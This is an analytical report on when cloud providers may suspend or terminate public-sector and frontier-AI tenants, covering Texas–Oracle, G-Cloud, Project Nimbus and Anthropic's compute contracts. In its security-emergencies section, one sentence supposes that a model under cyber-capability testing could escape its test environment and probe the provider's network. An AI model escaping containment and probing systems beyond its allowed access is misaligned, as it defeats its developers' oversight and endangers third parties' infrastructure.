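Texas obtained its protection mainly by negotiating. Its Department of Information Resources signs contracts that state agencies, universities, cities and other public bodies can use to place orders. The department's *Contract for Product, Services, and Related Services* with Oracle dates from April 2025. Oracle says the initial term ends on April 3, 2027, and the contract allows renewals for up to three more years.

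The main contract ranks first in the order of precedence. The state's standard terms come next, followed by two appendices on subcontracting and prices, the agency's purchase order, and then Oracle's general terms and its cloud schedule (Appendix F). For cloud services, Oracle's Data Processing Agreement and Service Specifications take precedence, except that the Specifications remain subject to the main contract. The termination rules are in the main contract, as agreed changes to the state's standard terms, so Oracle can't override them by updating its hosting policies.

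#### Click-through terms

Section 11 covers the terms that appear when someone installs software or opens an account. Oracle may not require any additional agreement that reduces the customer's rights or adds to its costs or obligations. If Oracle tries, the document is void and Oracle must still fulfil the order. The customer may instead end the order and treat this as a termination for Oracle's breach.

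This goes further than an ordinary order-of-precedence clause, which applies only when two documents conflict. For example, a new duty to send Oracle a monthly security report might not conflict with the contract, but it would be void because it would add to the customer's obligations. Updates to additional agreements apply only to later orders, unless the purchase order provides otherwise.

The protection has two limits. An agency can still agree to worse terms in the purchase order, so it has to read Oracle's order form as carefully as a private customer would. Section 11 also doesn't affect restrictions already in the contract's appendices, including those in the cloud schedule.

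#### Suspension

An agency has to read the cloud schedule for Oracle's grounds for suspending service. If the schedule follows Oracle's standard clause, Oracle can suspend service when it "believes" there is a violation of its acceptable use policy. But the main contract takes precedence over the schedule, and its section 11.1 requires Oracle to continue performance while a dispute is being resolved. The agency could argue that a contested accusation is a dispute and that Oracle must therefore keep the service on.

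Oracle could answer that a suspension the schedule allows is part of performing the contract. That is persuasive when an attack is in progress, but much less so when the dispute is about whether a chatbot's output was "false". Oracle could also point out that the duty to continue is in the part of section 11.1 that sets out what Oracle and the Department agree, and is not repeated in the part on disputes between Oracle and an individual customer.

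The second answer points to a real weakness. The Department could reply that its agreement with Oracle governs every order, and that a duty covering only disputes with the Department would do little for the agencies that use the services. An agency can avoid the argument by repeating the duty in its purchase order, which takes precedence over the cloud schedule.

Texas law makes an express exception for unpaid bills. A supplier may suspend work when a public body hasn't paid an undisputed amount on time, but it must first give written notice and wait at least ten days.

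#### Termination

The customer may end an order for services without a reason on 30 days' notice, but Oracle may not. Oracle may end the main contract for convenience, but existing orders continue for their own terms, up to three years after the contract ends. An agency with a five-year order could lose the part that runs past that limit. The Department may also require Oracle to continue performing for up to 90 days after the main contract expires.

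Before Oracle can terminate an order for the customer's breach, it must go through the dispute process in Chapter 2260 of the Texas Government Code. If the dispute remains unresolved, Oracle must then give the customer 30 days to cure the breach. Chapter 2260 provides for up to 270 days of negotiation before a contractor can ask for a hearing, so a state agency could have about 300 days before termination, ten times the usual cure period. The chapter covers claims against the state government, so a city or school district might have only the 30 days.

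Oracle can terminate more quickly in some cases. It may end an order on 30 days' notice if an infringement claim forces it to withdraw a product and this materially affects its ability to fulfil the order. Either side may also terminate if it determines that an event outside Oracle's control, such as a court order, will prevent Oracle from delivering in time.

Texas didn't remove the most expensive part of Oracle's terms. If Oracle terminates for the customer's breach, the customer still owes all sums remaining for the cloud services it ordered, which came to $120 million in the earlier example of an order at $60 million a year. If the agency terminates for convenience instead, it owes only what has accrued, unless the purchase order clearly states an early termination charge. That charge can't exceed three months' fees ($15 million in the example) plus a proportionate share of Oracle's set-up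 costs.

An agency that expects to lose a dispute should therefore consider giving notice that it is terminating for convenience while the statutory process is running. The clause doesn't withhold that right from a customer accused of a breach. Oracle would probably object that the agency was escaping the consequences of its conduct, but the wording favours the agency.

If Oracle wrongfully cuts off an agency, the contract caps damages for cloud services at twice the fees for the previous 12 months, compared with one year's fees in most standard agreements. The contract still excludes lost revenue, but this matters less to an agency than to a company because most agencies have little revenue to lose and would mainly want to recover the cost of emergency replacements. However, the exclusion also covers loss of "data or data use", and Oracle could argue that this includes an agency's loss of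 access to its data.

### The UK's G-Cloud

G-Cloud is the UK government's catalogue for buying cloud services. A public body that buys from it signs a standard "call-off contract", which prevails over the supplier's own filed terms if the two conflict. Under G-Cloud 15, Google Cloud filed its ordinary Terms of Service of October 13, 2025. These terms give customers 24 hours to correct a violation of the acceptable use policy and allow suspension for any late payment.

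Under the G-Cloud 14 call-off terms, the buyer may end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, but the supplier may not. Google's right to terminate for convenience conflicts with this, so it should have no effect. G-Cloud 14 is the previous version, so a buyer under G-Cloud 15 should check that the new form keeps the call-off terms described here.

The call-off terms also delay termination over unpaid bills. The supplier must notify the buyer and allow it five working days to pay an undisputed sum. If the buyer still doesn't pay, the supplier may end the contract, but only after the notice period in the order form. The template suggests at least 90 working days, which would give the buyer more than four months before the contract ended.

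Suspension is harder to judge than termination. The call-off terms set out when a supplier may end the contract, and they let the buyer suspend it, but they don't clearly forbid the supplier from suspending the service. Google could argue that its own suspension rules fill this gap without conflicting with the call-off terms, so the order of precedence doesn't come into play.

The buyer has a good reply on late payment, because the five working days and the long notice period would be worthless if Google could suspend the service the day after the due date. Google's argument is stronger on acceptable use violations, because the call-off terms have no comparable timetable that a suspension would defeat. A UK buyer that wants more than 24 hours should put the longer period in the order form.

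The filing may protect buyers against later changes to Google's terms. The supplier terms that apply are those submitted with the supplier's application, and Google submitted the October 2025 text. A buyer can therefore argue that it isn't bound by the September 2026 additions on the risk of non-payment and on breaches that can't be cured. Google would point to section 1.4 of the filed text, which lets it update the agreement by posting a new version. The buyer's argument seems stronger, because there would be little point in filing terms that the supplier could replace a month later.

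The UK's terms are worse for the buyer than Google's own in one respect, because they allow less time to remedy a material breach. Either side may terminate if the other hasn't remedied the breach within 15 working days, or about three weeks, while Google's terms allow 30 days.

The table assumes that a provider notifies a public body of a curable material breach on March 1, 2027, and that the body doesn't cure it.

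| Contract | Earliest termination for the breach | Provider's right to terminate without a reason |
|---|---|---|
| AWS standard agreement | March 31 | 30 days' notice |
| US federal contract with the GSA clause | No fixed date; the provider must pursue a claim and keep performing | None, unless the government's contract grants it |
| Texas–Oracle, state agency | About December 26, if negotiations take the full 270 days | None during an order |
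| G-Cloud 14 call-off | March 22 | None |

### Israel's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Two Israeli cases suggest how much a government can gain by negotiating over suspension. In 2021, Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to ministries and other public bodies, including the military. Microsoft lost its bid for the contract but continued to supply the Israeli military under other agreements.

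The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on October 29, 2025 that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the Israeli government's use of their services. According to the reports, which drew on leaked finance ministry documents, this applies even if the companies change their policies or conclude that Israel has broken their terms of service. If they cut off access, the companies would face financial penalties and a claim for breach of contract. The contract still prohibits some uses, such as reselling the technology.

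The reports also described a secret arrangement for alerting Israel when a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data. The companies' replies dealt mostly with this arrangement. Google rejected any suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations and said its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon said it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and has no process for getting around its confidentiality duties under binding orders. Israel's finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law.

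Neither company's reply directly contradicts the report about suspension. A contract can include Google's acceptable use policy but take away Google's usual remedy for a violation. Google could then complain or claim damages, but it couldn't switch off the service. An earlier statement also gives the report some support. When Israel announced the contract in 2021, a finance ministry lawyer told reporters that the tender would not allow the companies to shut down services because of boycott pressure. The contract has not been published, so outsiders can't tell whether it has exceptions for security emergencies or unpaid bills.

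Microsoft's agreements left it free to cut off services. In August 2025, the same three news organisations reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft began a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled certain Israeli defence ministry subscriptions and the associated storage and AI services, on the ground that its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

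Microsoft left the ministry's other services running, including cybersecurity. This fits the "minimum necessary part" limit in its Online Subscription Agreement, although a defence ministry probably has a negotiated agreement with different wording. Microsoft also said it had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the customer used, and hadn't looked at the customer's content. A provider can therefore find grounds to suspend a customer even if the customer has encrypted all its content.

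The suspension seems to have done little immediate harm to the unit's data. The Guardian reported that the unit had up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and moved it within days of the first article. A single 100-gigabit-per-second line running at 70 per cent of capacity would take about 11 days to transfer that much. The unit had seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement, but most customers won't have press coverage to warn them.

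If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, neither Google nor Amazon could have done what Microsoft did without breaching the contract. The comparison is imperfect because Israel negotiated Nimbus as a national contract with two companies competing for it, while Microsoft's agreements with the military had grown over many years. Still, it suggests that a government can get a leading provider to give up the right to suspend service for acceptable use violations. None of the company contracts discussed earlier includes that concession.

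A clause like the one in Nimbus would also prevent the provider from stopping a use that it, its employees or the public considered seriously wrong, as long as the customer's own law allowed that use. Providers therefore have good reason to refuse such terms to most buyers, and a government that requests them should expect the provider to ask which uses it has in mind.

### Microsoft's promise to European governments

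The contracts above restrict the provider's own decisions. European governments also worry that the US government might order an American provider to cut them off. On April 30, 2025, Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest" the measure by all available legal means, including in court.

Smith said that Microsoft would put this commitment in all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and that it would bind Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. Including the parent company is useful because a US order would probably be addressed to it, not to the Irish subsidiary that signs many European contracts. The public wording comes from the announcement, but a court would enforce the clause in the contract, so a government should compare the two.

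This promise doesn't cover companies, and it covers cities, regions and international organisations only if Microsoft extends it to them. The example customer couldn't rely on it even if all its servers were in Europe.

The scope of "cloud operations in Europe" is also uncertain. The phrase clearly covers an order to shut down Microsoft's European data centres, but that is the least likely kind of order. A government would more plausibly demand that Microsoft stop serving one ministry or one official. The customer could argue that serving a ministry in Paris is a cloud operation in Europe, and Microsoft would find that awkward to deny, but the clause should expressly mention orders aimed at a single customer.

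In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft said that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Both statements could be true if only Khan's account was affected. Sanctions of this kind usually prohibit US companies from serving the listed person even if no one sends them an order, so Microsoft could argue that it had received no order to contest.

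Even when the promise applies, it only commits Microsoft to challenging the order in court. Like any US company, Microsoft would have to comply with a binding order while its case was pending, unless a court put the order on hold. US courts tend to defer to the president on sanctions and national security, so they might not do that. A European government could lose service on the first day and learn a year later that the order was unlawful. If Microsoft had litigated as promised, the government would have no claim against it for that year.

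Microsoft also planned for the possibility of losing in court. It said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use the code. If a court required Microsoft to suspend operations, it would arrange for those partners to continue them. This might help more than the litigation, but the partners would also need the machines, trained staff and current copies of the customers' data, and a US order might forbid Microsoft to help them with any of these.

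AWS has put more emphasis on separating its infrastructure. In January 2026 it opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany, which has its own European management and which AWS designed to keep running if disconnected from the rest of the company's network. This reduces the practical damage a US cutoff order could do. But the parent company is still American, and an order could require it to use whatever control it has over the subsidiary. A European government that can't tolerate this risk needs a working copy of its essential systems with a provider outside US control, whatever AWS or another US provider promises.

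## Assessing a tenant that trains frontier AI models

A frontier-scale tenant rents billions of dollars' worth of capacity to train or serve leading AI models. It can probably win stronger concessions than Snap or Block.one did, but outsiders can rarely check because few of the contracts are public. The fullest account comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had to describe its suppliers to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026.

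### What Anthropic has disclosed

Investors first saw the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 and then amended several times. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the cancellation rights in the first version. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments from the November 2 amendment.

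| Supplier | Period | Commitment | When Anthropic may leave | When the supplier may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | After a material breach that Google doesn't cure | None reported |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | After a material breach that Amazon doesn't cure | None reported |
| Microsoft | November 2026 to June 2033 | At least $44.9 billion | After a material breach that Microsoft doesn't cure; also for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered | None reported |
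| SpaceXAI | Into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 | The same |

Anthropic owes the three cloud providers their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. The October filing put the Google minimum at about $114.5 billion, and the amendment a week later put it nearly $7 billion higher, so anyone citing a figure should give the date of the document it comes from.

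Reports of the filing call the first three agreements non-cancellable. As in Lyft's accounts, the term refers to the customer's duty to pay. It doesn't imply that the provider can't end the agreement or suspend service.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have probably given up the right to terminate for convenience. AWS appears to have done so for Lyft, whose contract was worth far less, and a provider that ended Anthropic's contract without a reason would struggle to claim the rest of the minimum commitment. The accounts of the filing report no terms on suspension, acceptable use, missed payments, insolvency or change of control for any of the four suppliers. The safest assumption is that each can at least suspend service over security threats and unpaid bills, as Google could under its contracts with Snap and Block.one.

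The filing doesn't include the contracts that would fill this gap. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic attached in October. They include a chip lease, a credit agreement and five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, but no agreement to host Anthropic's computing. Snap, by contrast, filed its Google contract in 2017 for a commitment about a sixtieth the size. Anthropic also blacked out parts of its exhibits, including the price of each pod of chips and the revenue targets attached to Google's financing.

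One of the missing clauses, on change of control, probably matters less for Anthropic than for other tenants. Google could end its agreement with Block.one if someone acquired more than half of the company. Nobody can take control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the market, because its co-founders' company holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust has the power to elect a majority of the directors.

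The prospectus also omits some suppliers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared it with 2026 filings by Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four: those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a US cloud company, but only Akamai named the relationship in its filings. Anyone assessing a tenant should therefore also search its suppliers' filings for the tenant's name.

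### The supplier that can leave on 90 days' notice

SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, develops the Grok models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. It began renting computers to Anthropic in May 2026. Under the terms in SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party can terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion.

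By October the arrangement had grown to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expected to start paying in December, once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity. The larger agreements also have initial non-cancellable periods, shown in the table. If those periods end on January 31 and March 31, 2027, and SpaceXAI gives notice the day after each one ends, Anthropic would lose the first block of capacity on May 2 and the second on June 30.

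SpaceXAI would supply a large share of Anthropic's computing. Anthropic would pay it $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, while the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft together average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure bill in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, or about $3.3 billion a month. These comparisons somewhat overstate SpaceXAI's share, because Anthropic may spend more than the minimums and its total bill is rising. Even so, Anthropic's largest supplier by monthly payments could soon be a competitor with the right to leave on three months' notice.

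The clause has some value to Anthropic too. If demand for Claude falls, Anthropic can give notice and avoid most of the $120.5 billion, which it can't do with the three cloud providers' minimums. In a shortage, though, even an even-handed clause strongly favors the supplier, because it can find another tenant sooner than the tenant can find other machines.

### OpenAI and the specialist suppliers

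OpenAI has published no prospectus, so its contracts are known only from what its suppliers disclose. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, at face value and including sums that are only upper limits. Most of OpenAI's total has no disclosed cancellation terms. That total includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion from the two developers, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

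These suppliers disclose the size of OpenAI's spending commitments much more readily than the contract terms. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft told investors that about 45 per cent of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue came from OpenAI. Investors can use that figure to judge how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI, but not to determine when Microsoft may suspend OpenAI's service.

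Companies that specialise in renting out AI chips tend to disclose more, because a single contract can make up most of their business. CoreWeave, the largest, reported that Microsoft accounted for 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue. By September 2025, CoreWeave also had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. Nebius announced a contract with Microsoft worth $17.4 billion through 2031. IREN announced a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion, under which Microsoft prepays 20 per cent and can terminate if IREN misses its delivery dates.

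Such contracts are weak evidence of what the four large providers would concede to a tenant. Microsoft is the customer in two of them, and it is far larger and richer than its suppliers, so it can demand terms that an AI developer might not get from Microsoft. However, Anthropic's right to cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered resembles the right Microsoft obtained from IREN, which suggests that large buyers now expect to be able to cancel over late delivery, whoever the supplier is.

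The specialist contracts also matter because Microsoft rents some of its chips from other companies. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in late October that some of this capacity was arriving late. A tenant of Microsoft may therefore be relying on a company it has no contract with. If that company fails or its lenders seize its equipment, the tenant can claim only against Microsoft, subject to any limits on compensation in their contract.

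### Whether mutual dependence protects the tenant

Many people in the industry would answer that providers need their largest tenants too. A provider that cut off a frontier AI developer would lose years of revenue and might be left with buildings it had borrowed money to construct. Other developers would notice and place their next orders elsewhere.

The argument is strongest for Oracle. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's $300 billion contract runs for about five years, or $60 billion a year on average. Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year was about $57 billion. In February 2026 Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year to build capacity for OpenAI and other large customers. It couldn't easily repay that money if it ended the OpenAI contract, which was meant to pay for the buildings.

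Amazon has less to lose. The loss of either Anthropic or OpenAI would be noticeable, but AWS would survive it. Anthropic's minimum spend averages about $11 billion a year, and Sean calculates that the whole $110 billion equals about 19 per cent of the roughly $578 billion that AWS's customers have committed to spend. If the $578 billion also includes everything OpenAI has committed, the two developers account for about 43 per cent of it.

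Many of these providers also own part of their tenant. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) notes that Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, primarily from its preferred stock in Anthropic. That gain is larger than Anthropic's average minimum payment for a year. If Amazon suspended Anthropic for long, it would damage an asset worth more to it than the revenue from Anthropic.

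But the provider's loss depends on how quickly it can rent the machines to someone else. Suppose a provider ends a contract worth $11 billion a year. If it finds a new tenant after three months at the same price, it loses $2.75 billion. If it needs a year, and the new tenant pays 30 per cent less, it loses $11 billion and then $3.3 billion a year. In 2026, when AI developers were competing for chips, the first outcome was much more likely. A shortage therefore makes the provider less dependent on the tenant while making it harder for the tenant to leave.

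Special-purpose sites used to be an exception. Amazon built a group of data centres in Indiana around its own Trainium chips, largely for Anthropic, and few other companies had software that could use so many of them. In February 2026, OpenAI also agreed to use Trainium on a large scale. Amazon now has a second tenant that could take over at least some of Anthropic's capacity, so it depends on Anthropic less than the size of the site suggests.

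SpaceXAI would have a commercial reason to end the agreements, even without another tenant, if it thought that training its own model was worth more than $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX's prospectus describes using the same data centres for its own AI, including Grok, and renting part of the capacity to others.

Mutual dependence also does little to discourage a provider from threatening to end the contract. A provider that can leave on 90 days' notice can use the threat to ask for a higher price, and a tenant that needs a year to replace the machines may have to pay it. Such a price rise might never be reported as a cutoff, even though the weak termination clause made it possible.

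The argument is therefore a good reason to expect that providers that borrowed money to build for one tenant will rarely choose to cut that tenant off for commercial reasons. It is much less reassuring about a supplier that can use the machines itself. It doesn't cover events in which the provider has little choice, or in which the tenant is no longer worth protecting.

### How long it takes to replace the capacity

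A developer can copy its model weights in minutes, so nearly all of the delay in moving elsewhere comes from finding machines and making the software work on them.

The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives an idea of how fast a determined buyer can sign contracts, though the machines can arrive much later. Anthropic signed its Microsoft agreement in November 2025, but the minimum spending period began only in November 2026. It has also committed to buy further capacity based on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. SpaceX was the fastest to deliver, supplying computers from the month of signing because it had already built the data centre for itself.

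Replacing capacity thus takes from weeks to more than a year, depending mainly on whether someone has finished machines to spare. A tenant that found spare machines once can't count on finding them again. If SpaceXAI gave notice under both agreements on April 1, 2027, Anthropic would lose the capacity on June 30. If a replacement took 12 months from signing, it would arrive on April 1, 2028, nine months later. Anthropic would have to do without computing it had valued at about $28 billion.

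Some suppliers may be unable to serve a developer that has lost its computing capacity, because their contracts with other customers forbid it. The chip company Cerebras, for example, has told investors that certain customer agreements, including one with OpenAI, restrict it from supplying named competitors.

Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller developer because it uses several suppliers, but it distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has power and permits and is running. Only running capacity helps in an emergency, so an assessor should ask the tenant how much of it would remain if its largest supplier left, and ignore sites still under construction.

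Short-term capacity can fill some of the gap, but it is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's spending on such capacity turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss in the third. Anthropic bought that capacity to meet demand while its other suppliers were still running. A developer that had lost a supplier would need more of it and would have less bargaining power, because sellers would know it was desperate.

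PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency migration would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, changes to its systems and slower service. SpaceX was then charging Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. If the migration cost has grown in line with the monthly payments, it would now be roughly $7 billion to $12 billion. This adjustment is crude, but the original estimate is almost certainly too low for a cutoff in 2027.

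#### Moving to different chips

The replacement machines may use different chips. In principle, any of the main AI chips can work with the same model weights, but the software used to run and train the model is less portable. Engineers write small programs, called kernels, that carry out the model's arithmetic on a particular chip. They also divide a large model among thousands of chips to suit each chip's memory and the network between them. On a new type of chip, they have to redo much of this and then check that the model still gives the same results, since small differences in rounding can build up during training.

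A developer might need many months to move its work to chips it has never used. Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it has working software for all three, though it would still have to move and test each job. Having this software provides protection that no contract clause could, but it is expensive because the developer has to maintain three versions for years in case it needs them.

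Serving customers is easier to move than training. A developer can spread its customers' requests over several sites and accept slower responses for a while, but a large training run normally needs tens of thousands of chips of the same kind, connected by a very fast network, which are hard to assemble from spare machines in different cities. After a cutoff, the developer would therefore probably keep its product running and postpone its next model. If its rivals release new models every few months, a nine-month delay could do lasting harm even if no customer noticed an interruption.

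### The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026, cloud providers had to decide whether to keep serving Anthropic, a frontier developer that the US government wanted to isolate. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic.

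The department's formal designation followed in early March, and Anthropic said its legal effect was much narrower than what had been announced. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each said publicly that they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unconnected with the department.

Those statements were mostly about selling Anthropic's models, so the compute contracts are better evidence of what happened to its capacity. Google signed its hosting agreement in March, the month of the formal designation, and kept amending it until October. Amazon signed its $110 billion agreement in April. Under other agreements from the same two months, Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares and Amazon about $5.0 billion. These deals make it unlikely that either company was preparing to drop Anthropic as a customer.

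A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, although an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. A provider that kept serving Anthropic during those weeks could cite serious doubts about whether the government had the power to stop it.

The episode is the best available evidence that providers won't automatically obey an official's public demand. AWS's standard agreement allows immediate termination to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so under those terms AWS could have treated Hegseth's announcement as a request and ended the contract that day. Instead, it signed a larger contract. The companies haven't disclosed whether Anthropic's negotiated agreement contained the same clause.

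Money probably influenced that choice. In 2022 the Defense Department awarded AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages more than that each year. A smaller developer, paying its provider perhaps $50 million a year, shouldn't expect the same loyalty from a company with billions of dollars in federal business to protect.

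The dispute continued after the spring. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. An export control could put more pressure on a provider than the designation did, because it is a legal rule with penalties.

The episode doesn't show how a provider would respond to a binding order addressed to it by name, but the provider would almost certainly comply while its lawyers challenged the order. Having several suppliers wouldn't help the tenant much. Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which protects it from a decision by any one of them, but all four are US companies and the US government could give them all the same order at once. Anthropic's capacity with the British company Nscale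 is less exposed to such an order, though Nscale also depends on American chips.

### Security emergencies

A provider facing an attack will act before considering its revenue. Frontier developers are attractive targets because thieves, including foreign governments, want their model weights. If an intruder controlled part of a developer's account, the developer and the provider would normally both want that part isolated, but they might disagree about how much to shut down and when to restore it.

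An unnecessarily broad suspension would waste about $100 million of rented computing for each day it idled the SpaceXAI machines, which rent for $3.1 billion a month. A training run wouldn't lose all its progress, because developers save copies of the model at intervals and can resume from the last one. An outage would do more harm to the product, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion comes to roughly $184 million a day, and some customers would switch to a competitor and not return.

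Large tenants have a good argument for a narrow suspension clause because they often occupy whole buildings. The usual reason for a wide suspension is the danger to other customers on shared machines, and this reason is much weaker where one tenant uses every machine in a building. The tenant can therefore ask the provider to cut the building's outside connections before switching off any computers, which would let a training run continue.

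The conduct of users is harder to deal with. A developer with many millions of users will always have some who break the rules, perhaps by using its model to attack other companies' networks. It therefore shouldn't accept AWS's standard right to suspend a whole account over an end user's breach. It needs a step-by-step procedure like the one Snap negotiated with Google.

The tenant's own experiments pose a similar problem. Developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, and a model that escaped its test environment might probe the provider's network. The provider would then have clear security grounds to suspend the tenant, and might struggle to tell the test from a real attack. Written approval for specified tests, with a phone number the provider can call at any hour, would prevent most such mistakes.

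### Missed payments

A provider has little reason to protect a tenant that can't pay. For Anthropic, this risk looked small at the end of 2026. It owed $69.8 billion under all its compute and infrastructure commitments in the 12 months after September 30. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, enough to cover those payments about 2.1 times even if it earned nothing. Anthropic (2026) reported that it then went public, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the underwriters' extra purchases. The sale raised about $93.5 billion before fees, although the prospectus also provided for sales by some existing shareholders, whose proceeds wouldn't go to the company.

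The risk grows in later years because Anthropic's costs are much more certain than its income. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the company's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's total commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November. The prospectus states what this requires: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

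Some of Anthropic's reserve funding would also become harder to obtain when Anthropic needed it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but the money depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's further $15 billion comes in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. A developer that cut back on computing because its sales had fallen could lose access to both. An assessor judging whether a tenant could pay through a bad year should therefore exclude conditional funding.

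Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic, and when they fall due it may deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. AWS's customers have no such right under its standard agreement.

A supplier can also respond to a breach by charging more interest, as Broadcom's financing suggests. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of rent, the higher rate adds $40 million a year. This suggests that Broadcom would keep accepting notes after at least some breaches, but at the higher rate. A cloud tenant could ask for a similar arrangement, in which a late payment raises the interest rate for 60 or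 90 days before the provider can suspend service.

OpenAI's position is harder to judge from outside. Cape Fear Advisors found that about 81 per cent of what appears to be OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, so a dispute over Microsoft's bills could affect most of OpenAI's service. A provider that is owed so much might wait for payment, since it would recover more from a working company than from a bankrupt one. But that would depend on whether it still expected the tenant's finances to improve, and other creditors might act first.

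### Non-renewal by an investor or a competitor

Once a tenant's contract has ended, a provider can stop serving it without breaching anything. Anthropic's minimum-spending periods with Microsoft and Google end in June and July 2033. Together these minimums average about $23 billion a year. If neither provider renewed, Anthropic would have to replace both at once. Amazon's agreement runs almost three years longer, but that would help only if Amazon had spare capacity then. A tenant can reduce this risk by staggering the end dates and requiring enough notice of non-renewal to build replacement capacity. At this scale, 24 months' notice would be more realistic than the 12 months that suits the example customer.

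Google's interests are the most mixed. It competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models, earns an average of at least $16.5 billion a year from renting computers to Anthropic, and owns part of the company. For now, the rent and the shares give Google good reasons to keep serving a rival. By 2033 it may have sold the shares, and it may need every chip it can make for its own models. A contract signed while the provider is an investor should therefore protect the tenant equally well after the provider sells its shares.

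The cloud providers that have invested in Anthropic can't easily use their shares to take control of it. Its non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic partners, and the agreements limit Amazon to a 12 per cent stake and Google to 14.99 per cent, unless the investor waives its own limit. The providers' influence comes mostly from supplying computing capacity and funding. In a difficult renewal negotiation, a provider could withhold conditional funding as well as capacity, so the tenant should avoid depending on the same company's goodwill for both in the same year.

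Some tenants are trying to rent less from cloud providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it has also agreed to about $161 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. A company that leases the chips and rents only the building could, in principle, move them if the landlord refused to renew. The move would take months and require another building with enough electricity, and the chips' lessor would have rights of its own. But the company would no longer have to comply with a cloud provider's acceptable use policy to use the chips.
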